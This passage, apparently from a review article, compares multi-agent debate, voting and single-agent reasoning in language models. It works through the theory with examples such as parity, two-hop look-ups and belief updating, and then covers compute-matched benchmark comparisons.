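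### Parity with one agent and with four

Parity asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. For the string 11100100, one agent can keep a running result, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The results after each bit are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The string has four 1s, so the final 0 is correct. Each of the seven updates after the first bit depends on the previous result.

Four agents would receive 11, 10, 01 and 00.

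1. All four combine their own two bits at the same time and get 0, 1, 1 and 0.
2. Agent 1 sends its 0 to agent 2, which combines it with its own 1 and gets 1. Meanwhile agent 3 sends its 1 to agent 4, which combines it with its own 0 and gets 1.
3. Agent 2 sends its 1 to agent 4, which combines the two 1s and gets 0, meaning even.

The agents made 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 updates, as many as the single agent, but in three stages instead of seven. They had to send three messages to do this. With 1,024 bits, one agent needs 1,023 updates in a row, 32 agents need 36 stages, and 1,024 agents need 10. Most of the reduction in stages comes from the first few dozen agents.

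This works because each piece has a short summary that stays valid whatever comes before it. Agent 3 can report "odd" without knowing the first four bits. The same is true of any task with a fixed set of possible changes in which combining any two gives another in the set, such as tracking five balls as people swap them between bins. The problem can therefore be solved with a shorter chain than the seven updates the single agent used.

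Replacing these messages with a vote can require far more agents. Suppose every voter reads the whole string but can write only about log N tokens before answering. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that for the vote to always get parity right, the number of voters must be at least 2 to the power of some root of N, up to constants. The exchange above needs only N agents. The proof covers only error-free voting, but they conjecture that something similar holds for voting with good accuracy.

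Real agents make mistakes at each step. If every update has an independent error probability ε, the final parity is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^(N−1)) ÷ 2

With ε at 1%, that is 6.6% for 8 bits and 36% for 64 bits. A single agent with the same error rate per update does equally badly, since it makes the same number of updates. Dividing the string among agents can therefore improve accuracy only if shorter pieces make each step more reliable. In tests with Llama models, agents that exchanged partial results did better on parity than agents that voted, and their lead grew with the length of the string. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues programmed the order of messages themselves, so the tests show that models can follow a good division of labour, not that they would find one.

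### A two-hop question

Now suppose the agents hold facts about people, and the question is "Who is the friend of Mary's boss?" Agent 1 holds "Mary's boss is Paula" and agent 3 holds "Paula's friend is George". Agent 2 manages the search. It asks everyone for Mary's boss, and agent 1 replies "Paula". Agent 2 then asks everyone for Paula's friend, and agent 3 replies "George".

One agent with all the facts would make the same two look-ups in the same order and send no messages. With more agents, each has a shorter list to search, but agent 3 can't look up the right friend until Paula has been found. It could avoid waiting by sending the friend of every person on its list, but that would mean sending the whole list instead of a one-bit summary.

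When the facts for a k-hop question alternate between two agents, the amount of information they must exchange grows in proportion to k. Each message carries only a few bits, so the depth can't fall much below k, though the proof leaves room for a logarithmic factor. In the experiments, a managed search like this one generally beat voting, and its advantage grew with the number of hops. At four hops, voting sometimes did better, probably because each round of messages in the search added a chance of failure.

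The treasure chest problem has the same form. Parallel agents can shorten a chain that breaks into pieces with short summaries, but they help little when each result determines what to look up next. They also can't take any kind of step that a single agent couldn't.

### Information and the ability to use it

When agents work from messages, they may lose something that was in the original text. Tran and Kiela, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, build an argument for single agents on this. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the messages depend on the answer only through C, the data-processing inequality applies:

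I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

It also limits accuracy. Suppose some rule predicts the answer from the messages and is wrong 20% of the time. An agent that has C could generate the same messages, apply the same rule and also be wrong 20% of the time. It might also have a better rule. The lowest error achievable from C is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

Tran and Kiela make an exception for models that use their context poorly. They represent the degraded context as a damaged copy of C, with parts deleted, masked or buried among distractors. The inequality compares M only with the original C, so well-organised messages could contain more information about the answer than the damaged copy does. This exception assumes that the agents writing the messages read C without the same damage. If they are copies of the same model, they plausibly avoid the damage because each reads a shorter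 piece of C.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory does not account for the work of computing an answer. Du and colleagues' arithmetic question, 8+14×15+20−3×26, already determines its answer, 160. Once C includes the question, no mathematical uncertainty about Y remains, and the lowest achievable error is zero. A message that copies the question and a message that contains only "160" carry the same information about the answer as the question itself, but only "160" saves the reader from having to calculate it.

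The inequality doesn't account for that work, because it uses the lowest error achievable by any possible rule, including rules that no model could run. When a question fully determines its answer, as in most maths and logic problems, the limit is computation, and the inequality can't rank the designs. In a parity problem, for example, a partial result such as "odd" contains far less information than the bits behind it, but it leaves less computation to do.

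The argument does apply when an agent receives only a lossy summary. If a planner shortens "35 fewer rubies than diamonds" to "35 rubies", a worker who sees only the plan can't recover the correct number of rubies, 140. Debating agents normally keep the full question in context alongside the messages, so they lose no information. Tran and Kiela's benchmark results favour single agents at equal reasoning budgets, but the inequality explains those results only to the extent that the multi-agent systems lost information.

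### Belief during a debate

Copies of a model can have the same information and still give different answers. Choi and colleagues model what happens when such agents read one another's answers. Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

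Suppose three identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. All three then see the same three answers, so each agent's weights still match the others'.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3, 5 | 0.375 |
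| 1 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5, 3 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6, 2 | 0.750 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.6. On average 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the answers are right, so the expected weight on the right answer is 4.8 out of 8, or 0.6. The same calculation works from any row of the table, so the expected belief after the next round always equals the current belief. A debate that has fallen to 0.375, for example, has no tendency to recover.

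Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. Individual debates move towards or away from the truth, but the movements cancel out on average.

Meanwhile the total weight grows from 5 to 8, 11 and 14. Three wrong answers in the first round pull the belief from 0.6 down to 0.375, but if they arrive when the total is 14 and the belief is still 0.6, it falls only to 0.49. The agent has become harder to move, and in that sense more certain, with no expected gain in correctness. This reading follows from the model's definitions, but Choi and colleagues prove only that the expected belief stays level, and the total weight in their model is not the same as a language model's stated confidence. The agent becomes more certain because it counts every answer as new evidence, even when the other agents have only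 repeated what they read in the previous round.

Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the benefit of debate comes from the vote. But their theorem is about each agent's belief, and the accuracy of a vote can change while average belief stays the same. In the example, a vote among the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one round of discussion is right 64.2% of the time. If the starting weights are 2 and 3 instead, so that the agents lean towards the wrong answer, discussion raises the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. Both effects are tiny, but the second shows that a vote can be more accurate after neutral discussion than before it.

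The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another, or when every agent reads only its own answers. It can fail when agents read only some of the others. In a ring of four where only agent 1 answers correctly, its two neighbours see the right answer but the agent opposite does not, so the neighbours' beliefs diverge from that agent's.

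It also fails for individual agents of different ability, though the group average can stay the same. If three agents, each with a total weight of 5, start with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their expected beliefs after one round are 0.725, 0.6 and 0.475. The weakest agent has improved by as much as the strongest has got worse, so the average is still 0.6. A study that reported only the weakest agent's progress would make the debate look useful.

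In Choi and colleagues' tests of one Qwen model, the average agent's accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less over five rounds on four of seven question sets, and fell by four to nine points on the other three. Some debates may therefore reduce accuracy rather than produce only neutral drift.

### Why voting works and why good panels disagree

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, explains why voting works. If voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of 5 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. Choi and colleagues prove a version for more than two options, in which the right answer only has to be the single most likely one, even if its probability is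 well below one half. The number of voters that guarantees a reliable result grows with the number of options and shrinks with the square of the right answer's lead over the runner-up.

It is reasonable to assume that repeated attempts by one model at the same question are independent. The weaker assumption is that the model's most likely answer is correct. On questions where that answer is wrong, a larger vote is more likely to return it.

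The jury theorem's assumptions also imply that the members of a good panel will usually disagree. Suppose five independent agents are each right 80% of the time on a two-option question. Their majority is right 94% of the time, but all five agree on only 33% of questions. With eleven agents, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and at least one agent dissents on 91% of questions. Dissent is therefore no sign that a panel is bad. If five agents with 80% accuracy agreed on nearly every question, their errors could not be independent.

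### What has to change for debate to beat a vote

In the neutral model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a careful proof counts the same as a lucky guess. The replies to Choi and colleagues all give agents something besides these counts to base their answers on.

Hu and colleagues (not the group that measured effective depth) published a model in 2025 in which agents weigh what a response says. Yoa, Sim and colleagues restate it in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026). In this model, every response reflects a hidden concept, such as a correct or mistaken understanding of the problem. Agents judge how likely each response would be under each concept, then update their beliefs about the concepts by Bayes' rule.

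Suppose two agents give wrong responses, each twice as likely under the mistaken concept as under the correct one, and a third gives a right response that is ten times as likely under the correct concept. If both concepts were equally plausible at the start, the odds are now 10 to 4 in favour of the correct one, even though the agents would vote 2 to 1 for the wrong answer.

This reply drops the assumption that all answers carry equal weight. It instead assumes that at least one first-round response fits the true concept better than it fits any false concept, and that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. Copies of a model that share a blind spot can violate both conditions. One theorem shows that a group with such a response does better in the next round than a group without one, but not that the group improves on its own previous round. Another theorem does show, under additional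 conditions, that the debate's final answer beats the initial vote.

Yoa and colleagues combine the two models by using discussion selectively. The agents are no longer symmetric, because one leader answers alone and consults another agent only when the probabilities of its answer tokens suggest that it is unsure. The expected gain over the leader alone is at least the product of the share of unsure cases, the chance that a consulted agent has a suitable correct response, and the improvement that such a response brings. With values of 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain would be at least 3 points. But they assume that the improvement is positive and that consultation does no harm when no agent has the correct response. Both assumptions are in dispute, so the theorem mainly shows where to use computation if discussion works.

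In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the counting but let confident answers count for more. They prove that belief in the right answer then rises on average, provided that more confident answers are more often right. In the example with weights 3 and 2, suppose right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.6, and agents add these numbers to the weights instead of adding one. The expected belief after a round rises from 0.600 to 0.618. It falls to 0.582 if the two confidences are swapped, and stays at 0.600 if every agent always states 0.92.

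Confidence helps here when it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, since agents that are all equally overconfident gain nothing on average. It must also do so among answers to the same question, where Zenn and Geiping often found an answer's probability to be a weak guide. Zhu and colleagues therefore train their agents to state their confidence more accurately and to use it, and they acknowledge that poor confidence estimates could undo the benefit.

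Their system also generates ten answers and starts the debate from five that are as varied as possible. With a Qwen model, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. To prove that variety helps, they assume that more distinct starting answers never reduce the chance of success, which is not obvious. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the varied group contains two right answers out of five, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. It is still the most common answer, but a vote among all ten, which the system had already generated, would have given it a much clearer lead.

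*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that agents only count one another's answers. After reading the other agents' responses, each agent also forms a private critique, which adds its own weight to the count. The agent's belief in the right answer rises if the share of the critique's weight on that answer is larger than the agent's current belief in it.

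In the running example, suppose the critique adds a total weight of 1 each round, with an expected 0.8 on the right answer. Belief rises from 0.600 to 5.6 ÷ 9 = 0.622. Later gains shrink because the critique's weight is a smaller share of a growing total. Even if the critique keeps a constant advantage of 0.2 over current belief, belief reaches only about 0.65 after three rounds and 0.69 after ten. That advantage also gets harder to keep as belief improves. The agents read increasingly similar text and their errors become more correlated, which reduces the effective number of independent votes. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve early and then level off or decline.

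To create the advantage, they train a model on pairs of its own solutions, usually conflicting ones, and reward it when its final answer is right. The theorem assumes the advantage, so only experiments can show whether training produces it. The theorem also doesn't require the critique to come from reading another agent's solution. An agent that rechecked the problem alone could have the same advantage, which is why the reflection control matters.

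Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate finding a right answer from choosing it. They call a question recoverable when some agent's first answer is right but the vote is wrong. When debate flips a wrong vote to a right answer, it has either recovered an answer that some agent gave at first or reached one that no agent gave. The net gain is still the number of these flips minus the number from right to wrong.

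Suppose the vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. Another 15 are recoverable, because at least one agent has the right answer, and no agent has the right answer to the remaining 15. If a debate recovers 6, solves 1 that no agent had right, and loses 7 that the vote had right, the total is still 70. We can use the same count for any method to see where a gain came from, but not to predict one.

The prediction follows if agents can treat true and false answers differently. Zhao and colleagues add evidence from verification to the counts of agents' answers, using one agent's answer as the unit. An agent whose belief in the right answer is 0.6 moves towards it only if more than 60% of the new evidence favours it. If two agents give the wrong answer and one gives the right answer, a model with no prior preference moves towards the right answer only if verification favours it by more than the weight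 of one agent's answer.

They tested whether models use such evidence by fixing the candidate answers and changing only the messages a model read. Three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, averaged over two models and two sets of questions. Models also favoured the right answer more after reading correct reasoning with its stated answer removed than after reading wrong reasoning of the same length. This shows that models respond to the content of an argument as well as to the answer attached to it. However, a model that followed every argument equally would produce the same gap, because correct reasoning would push it towards the right answer and wrong reasoning would push it away. It would be better evidence of verification if correct reasoning moved a model further from its neutral starting point than wrong reasoning did.

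## Benchmark comparisons at equal computing cost

Experiments are needed to test whether debate beats a vote in practice, and their results depend heavily on the baseline. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate frameworks with four models on nine benchmarks. They adjusted the number of rounds so that every framework made about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, the debate method of Du and colleagues scored 74.7%, compared with 65.3% for one agent given only the question. But one agent also told to think step by step scored 80.7%, and a vote among such attempts scored 82.1%.

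Zhang and colleagues tested five multi-agent frameworks on 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Each framework beat step-by-step prompting by a statistically significant margin in at most five combinations. The frameworks usually did beat an agent given only the question, so the gains in earlier papers were real, but they are little evidence that discussion between agents helps.

Researchers can separate the effect of discussion from that of extra computation by giving a simpler method the same amount of computation as the multi-agent system. Any remaining difference in performance comes from how the system uses that computation.

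### What to hold equal

"Equal cost" can mean several things. Suppose three agents debate a 100-token question for two rounds, each writing a 500-token solution per round. In round two, each agent rereads the question and reads the other two agents' solutions. Together the agents write 3,000 tokens and read 3,600, while a single agent answering once writes 500 and reads 100.

| What the experimenter holds equal | The debate's cost | Attempts a vote gets for that cost |
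|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 6 | 6 |
| Tokens written | 3,000 | 6 |
| All tokens, read and written | 6,600 | 11 |
| Running time | about the same as writing 3,290 tokens | 6.5 |

Counting arithmetic operations gives nearly the same result as counting all tokens, because a model does about as many operations for a token it reads as for one it writes. Running time differs because the hardware can process a whole prompt at once but must load the model's weights from memory again for every new token. The formulas in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, by Wunderlich and colleagues, imply that their 70-billion-parameter model takes about 176 microseconds to write a token and 14 to read one. Reading therefore adds relatively little running time, which favors debate, where agents read each other's answers.

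Some researchers count only thinking tokens, meaning the intermediate reasoning. This excludes prompts and final answers, so reading one another's messages adds nothing to the agents' token count.

### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven question sets, two of them in maths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Best debate" is the design, out of the nine they tried, with the highest average across the seven sets.

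| | One agent | Best debate | Vote among the five first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven sets | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without maths | 67.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven sets | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without maths | 57.4 | 64.6 | 66.1 |

This comparison favoured debate in two ways. The researchers picked the best of nine designs after seeing the scores, and the debates generated 15 answers per question while the vote used only the first five. The vote still did better overall with both models.

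With Qwen, however, the vote's lead came entirely from maths. On arithmetic the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%, so discussion turned many correct majorities into wrong ones. On the other five sets, the debate was about one point ahead. With Llama, the vote led both on maths and on the other sets. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on two sets, and the vote and the debate nearly tied on both.

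In another version of the debate, each agent adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This change made debate more like voting and raised Qwen's average to about 76.3%, still slightly below the vote's average.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting at an equal number of answers, using 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote among nine independent attempts by the same model. Averaged over four sets of 100 questions, one agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate and voting were statistically indistinguishable on arithmetic, school maths and MMLU, but voting scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions.

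Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote and took 1.6 times as long. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but the debating agents kept rereading a growing transcript. With the same total number of tokens, the vote could have included about 30 attempts. Most of debate's benefit came early. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, and further rounds added nothing.

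Some of debate's apparent failures were technical faults. Five of the models write very long reasoning, and their debate transcripts filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but by 0.06 after Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the windows and reran the affected tests. Researchers who don't check for empty answers could mistake this fault for a weakness of debate.

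### Multi-hop questions with a limit on thinking

A vote spends extra computation on more attempts. The other simple option is to let one agent think for longer. Tran and Kiela tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using four models and two sets of questions that need several linked facts, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens:

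- Sequential: a planner writes ordered steps, a separate worker does each one, and an aggregator gives the answer.
- Parallel subtasks: workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

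These are average scores, in percent, over all the models and both question sets.

| Token limit | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
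| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Four of the five designs beat the single agent at 100 tokens, and none did at 500 or more. But 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning with any design, and much of the lead is an artefact of Google's Gemini models treating the requested budget as a guide. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the reported use was 84 tokens for the single agent, 310 for the debate and 320 for the sequential team. Counting only the two open models, which kept to the limit, reduces debate's average lead from 8.0 points to 2.2. The single agent's average at 100 tokens also rose from 29.0% to 33.7% when the researchers told it to consider several readings of the question before answering.

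At the other end of the table, systems with nearly equal scores used very different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a single Qwen agent on FRAMES used about 1,300 and scored 26.3%. Debate used about 4,100 and scored 24.0%, and the parallel roles used about 4,900 and scored 27.1%. The teams used three to four times as many tokens as the single agent for about the same score.

However, this experiment tested a weak form of debate. The debaters had instructions to reason privately and output only a final answer, so each critic saw an answer without the reasoning behind it. In the original debate experiments, hiding the reasoning eliminated debate's advantage on MMLU. Tran and Kiela's results are therefore better evidence against splitting a question into steps than against stronger forms of debate.

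They also tested their prediction that teams help when a single agent's context is damaged. They let Qwen write its reasoning, replaced some of it with random tokens, and then asked for the answer. With 30% replaced, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led with 22.5% to the single agent's 20.0%. When they inserted irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. The results support the predicted mechanism, but a model's own reasoning is rarely 70% random tokens.

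*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) shows that methods with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. The study allowed two models of about 8 billion parameters 960 written tokens per question for a single answer, a three-attempt vote or a seven-call debate. On MuSiQue, the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate used between 422 and 518.

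| | One answer | Vote among three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Each method won at least once. Llama's collapse on GSM8K may have happened because each debater had only 192 tokens for its opening solution. Ministral's vote also did far worse than its single answer, which the researchers attribute to a poor choice of sampling temperature for arithmetic.

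Debate helped most when the three voters gave three different answers. This happened with Llama on 74 MuSiQue questions, and debate got 35% of them right, compared with 16% for the vote. But three different answers leave the vote without a majority. A few more attempts might have produced one, and the vote had plenty of unused tokens for them.

### Results that favour several agents

Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated each method's running time. Besides debate, they tested mixture-of-agents, in which several agents answer in parallel and a second layer of agents reads all the answers and writes improved ones. Later layers repeat this step until one agent writes the final answer. All the agents were copies of the same model.

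A single chain of thought scored 64.3%, compared with 68.7% for the best voting setup, 70.0% for the best debate setup and 71.4% for the best mixture-of-agents setup. Multi-agent methods also gave the best accuracy for the computation they used on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. An agent that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer did worse than a single chain of thought, so extra passes alone did not help.

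The differences from the vote are 1.3 and 2.7 points, and each score has a 95% margin of about three points either way. Because every method answered the same questions, the differences are more certain than those margins imply, but the researchers don't report a paired test. They also compare each method at its best setting, and they tried many more settings for debate and mixture-of-agents than for voting. This favors those two methods, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, mixture-of-agents did well across a range of settings, so luck doesn't fully explain its result.

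Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, report that debate outperformed voting on a practical task. Agents used a product's photo and title to choose an attribute that the text didn't state, such as shape or neckline. On 1,610 products, a single GPT-4o agent scored 85.7%. A vote among ten attempts scored 86.7%, and two agents debating for five rounds, also ten calls, scored 87.9%.

But the 87.9% score combines the best round for each product category: round five for clothing, round three for home goods, and round two for the rest. Choosing those rounds requires the answer key. A separate table lists the five-round debate at 86.8%, although its category scores imply 87.2%, so the true lead over the vote is between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

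The evidence for the two-round debate is stronger. That debate scored 87.4% with only four calls, beating the ten-call vote by 12 products. Adding agents did not help, since five agents debating for two rounds scored 86.2%, below the vote. Wunderlich and colleagues had recommended adding agents before adding rounds, so even the studies that favour debate differ on how to run it.

### Mixing different models

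Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so there is good reason to mix models. When Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick a model at random from a varied set, every debate framework they tested improved. But this compares mixed debates with debates between copies, and a vote among the same mixture of models might have gained just as much.

Ferreira and colleagues controlled for computation. They built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's three-round debate with a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.0 point (95% range 0.5 to 1.6). A second sample of questions gave almost the same result. Teams of four models did about equally well with either method, though debate scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU in one arrangement where the weakest of four models filled two places.

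On knowledge questions, some mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by more than ten points. In those cases, voting gained an average of 16.4 points and debate gained 13.5, so most of the benefit came from having different models rather than from their discussion.

The strength of the members mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%. Wunderlich and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mixture-of-agents, which scored 71.4% with five large models but 67.5% when they replaced two of the five with small ones. Three large models with fewer layers did better than this mixed team, scoring 70.1%.

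Giving copies of one model different personalities is a simpler way to add variety, but it usually lowered accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose the three most different ones for each model. Average accuracy fell from 84.4% in ordinary debate to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy even more, by 4.3 points on school maths and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Playing any role seems to interfere with small models' work, so the losses probably don't come from very different agents failing to understand one another.

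Debate may do better when agents have more relevant roles. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, and debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote. But on school maths, also with suitable roles, debate scored 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

Exam questions are a poor test of how well agents divide up work, because one agent can easily do the whole job. Kim and colleagues studied tasks in which agents use tools over many steps. Across 260 configurations, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents that debate as equals, agents that report to a coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two.

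Their formulas for compute use show why the type of task matters. One agent working for 10 steps makes about 10 model calls, while three independent agents working for 10 steps each make about 30 in total, and two rounds of debate raise this to about 60. To keep the total equal, each agent has to take fewer steps and use some of its calls for messages. This does little harm when the task has separate parts, but it hurts performance when every step depends on the one before.

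A coordinated team scored about 81% higher than a single agent, in relative terms, on financial analysis, where agents could look into separate parts of a question at the same time. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by as much as 70%, on planning in the Minecraft-based game, where each move changes which moves are possible next. These effects are much larger than any in the debate studies.

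Kim and colleagues found that teams help less as the single agent gets better, because coordination takes effort and agents pass on one another's errors. Tran and Kiela did not find this pattern. In their tests, the single agent matched or beat debate at useful budgets whether the model was weak or strong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the disagreement to differences in the tasks and in how computation was measured. Kim and colleagues held the number of steps equal on work such as editing code, while Tran and Kiela held thinking tokens equal on factual questions. One step can contain a few words of reasoning or several pages, so the two controls can favour different designs.

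### Why the results conflict

The table shows how many percentage points debate gained or lost against the main control in each study.

| Comparison | Held equal | Debate minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen | Nothing (the vote had a third as many answers) | −3.1 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama | Nothing (the vote had a third as many answers) | −2.5 |
| Tran and Kiela, 1,000 tokens | Limit on thinking tokens | −3.0 |
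| Ferreira and colleagues, one model | Number of answers | −0.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, three models | Number of answers | −1.0 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Running time, approximately | +1.3 |
| Huang and Caragea, five rounds | Calls | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, four tests | Limit on written tokens | −22.6 to +4.6 |

The cost measure explains less of the conflict than one might expect. Running time favours debate, and a count of all tokens would have allowed Wunderlich and colleagues' vote more attempts. But the extra attempts would not have closed the gap with debate, since a vote among 20 attempts did no better than a vote among ten.

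The type of question doesn't explain why the results differ either. On CommonsenseQA, debate beat voting by 2.7 points with Choi and colleagues' Qwen model but lost by about the same amount with their Llama model. It also lost by 2.3 points across Ferreira and colleagues' 23 models. The budget matters mainly when it is too small for a method to work properly, as when a model is limited to 100 thinking tokens or a debater to a 192-token solution.

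The remaining differences are mostly small and go in both directions. Sampling error, the choice of the best setting and details of the prompts can produce differences of this size. On questions with short answers, debate between copies of a model is thus roughly as accurate as a vote of the same size, and it uses more computation if the text the models read is counted. Mixture-of-agents may be a real exception. Its lead in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests was twice as large as debate's, and no other study here compared the same design with a vote that used equal computation. The most similar design, Choi and colleagues' debate with a central agent that rewrites the group's answer, did worse than a single agent on average, though with much smaller models.

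The clearer gains come when a team does something a vote can't. Kim and colleagues' financial task is one example. Another is AgentVerse, one of the frameworks Zhang and colleagues tested. It scored 85.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against 78.1% for chain-of-thought. AgentVerse runs the code and reports the result to its agents, which gives them new information. A single agent with the same tool could also use that information.

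### What these comparisons leave open

On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tran and Kiela's sequential team of agents scored 4.4 points below the single agent. Only the team was right on 72 questions, and only the single agent was right on 124. The difference in accuracy doesn't explain why the answers changed, and the team's 72 could have come from better checking, a wider search or luck.

Choosing the best method for each question would raise accuracy far more than choosing one method for all of them. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi calculate that always choosing correctly between a single answer, a vote and debate would have raised accuracy on MuSiQue by about 14 points with either model. Part of that gain would be luck, since any three noisy methods will sometimes be right on different questions. When they used debate only if all three voters disagreed, accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points, but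 neither gain was statistically significant. This simple rule misses cases in which all three voters give the same wrong answer.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the frontier models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because strong ones already score too high on these benchmarks for any method to improve them much. Wunderlich and colleagues tested only models without extended reasoning. The strongest model in any of these controlled comparisons is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Tran and Kiela ran on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. It scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team. With Gemini 2 Flash, an older and weaker model, the single agent had led by 3.9 points.

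Stronger models could change the result in either direction. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that a team adds less when a single agent is already capable, but personas also hurt performance less as models got better. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, a debate between varied personas beat the vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. Each set had only 100 questions, so this is weak evidence.

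Most of these benchmarks also use questions that fit easily into one context. A job that takes an agent many hours can produce more text than one context can hold. When it does, the proof that a single agent can imitate a team no longer applies. Dividing the work can help more on such jobs, but they are also the hardest to test against a single agent given the same amount of computation.

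## Experiments that trace how critique changes an answer

A benchmark score can't show whether critique did any of the work, so researchers also follow individual critiques. A critique improves an answer only if three things happen in order:

1. Detection: the critic objects to an answer that really is wrong.
2. Uptake: the next answer differs from the one the critic objected to.
3. Repair: the new answer is right.

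In the treasure chest problem, suppose one agent gives a total of 560 and a reviewer correctly detects the error, objecting that the 35 should be subtracted only from the rubies. If the agent thanks the reviewer and resubmits 560, there is no uptake. If it changes its answer to 525, there is uptake but no repair. The answer is repaired only if the agent changes it to 595. Critics also raise false alarms about correct answers, which are best left unchanged, so an agent that acts on every critique is not necessarily better than one that ignores some.

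### Early work on self-correction

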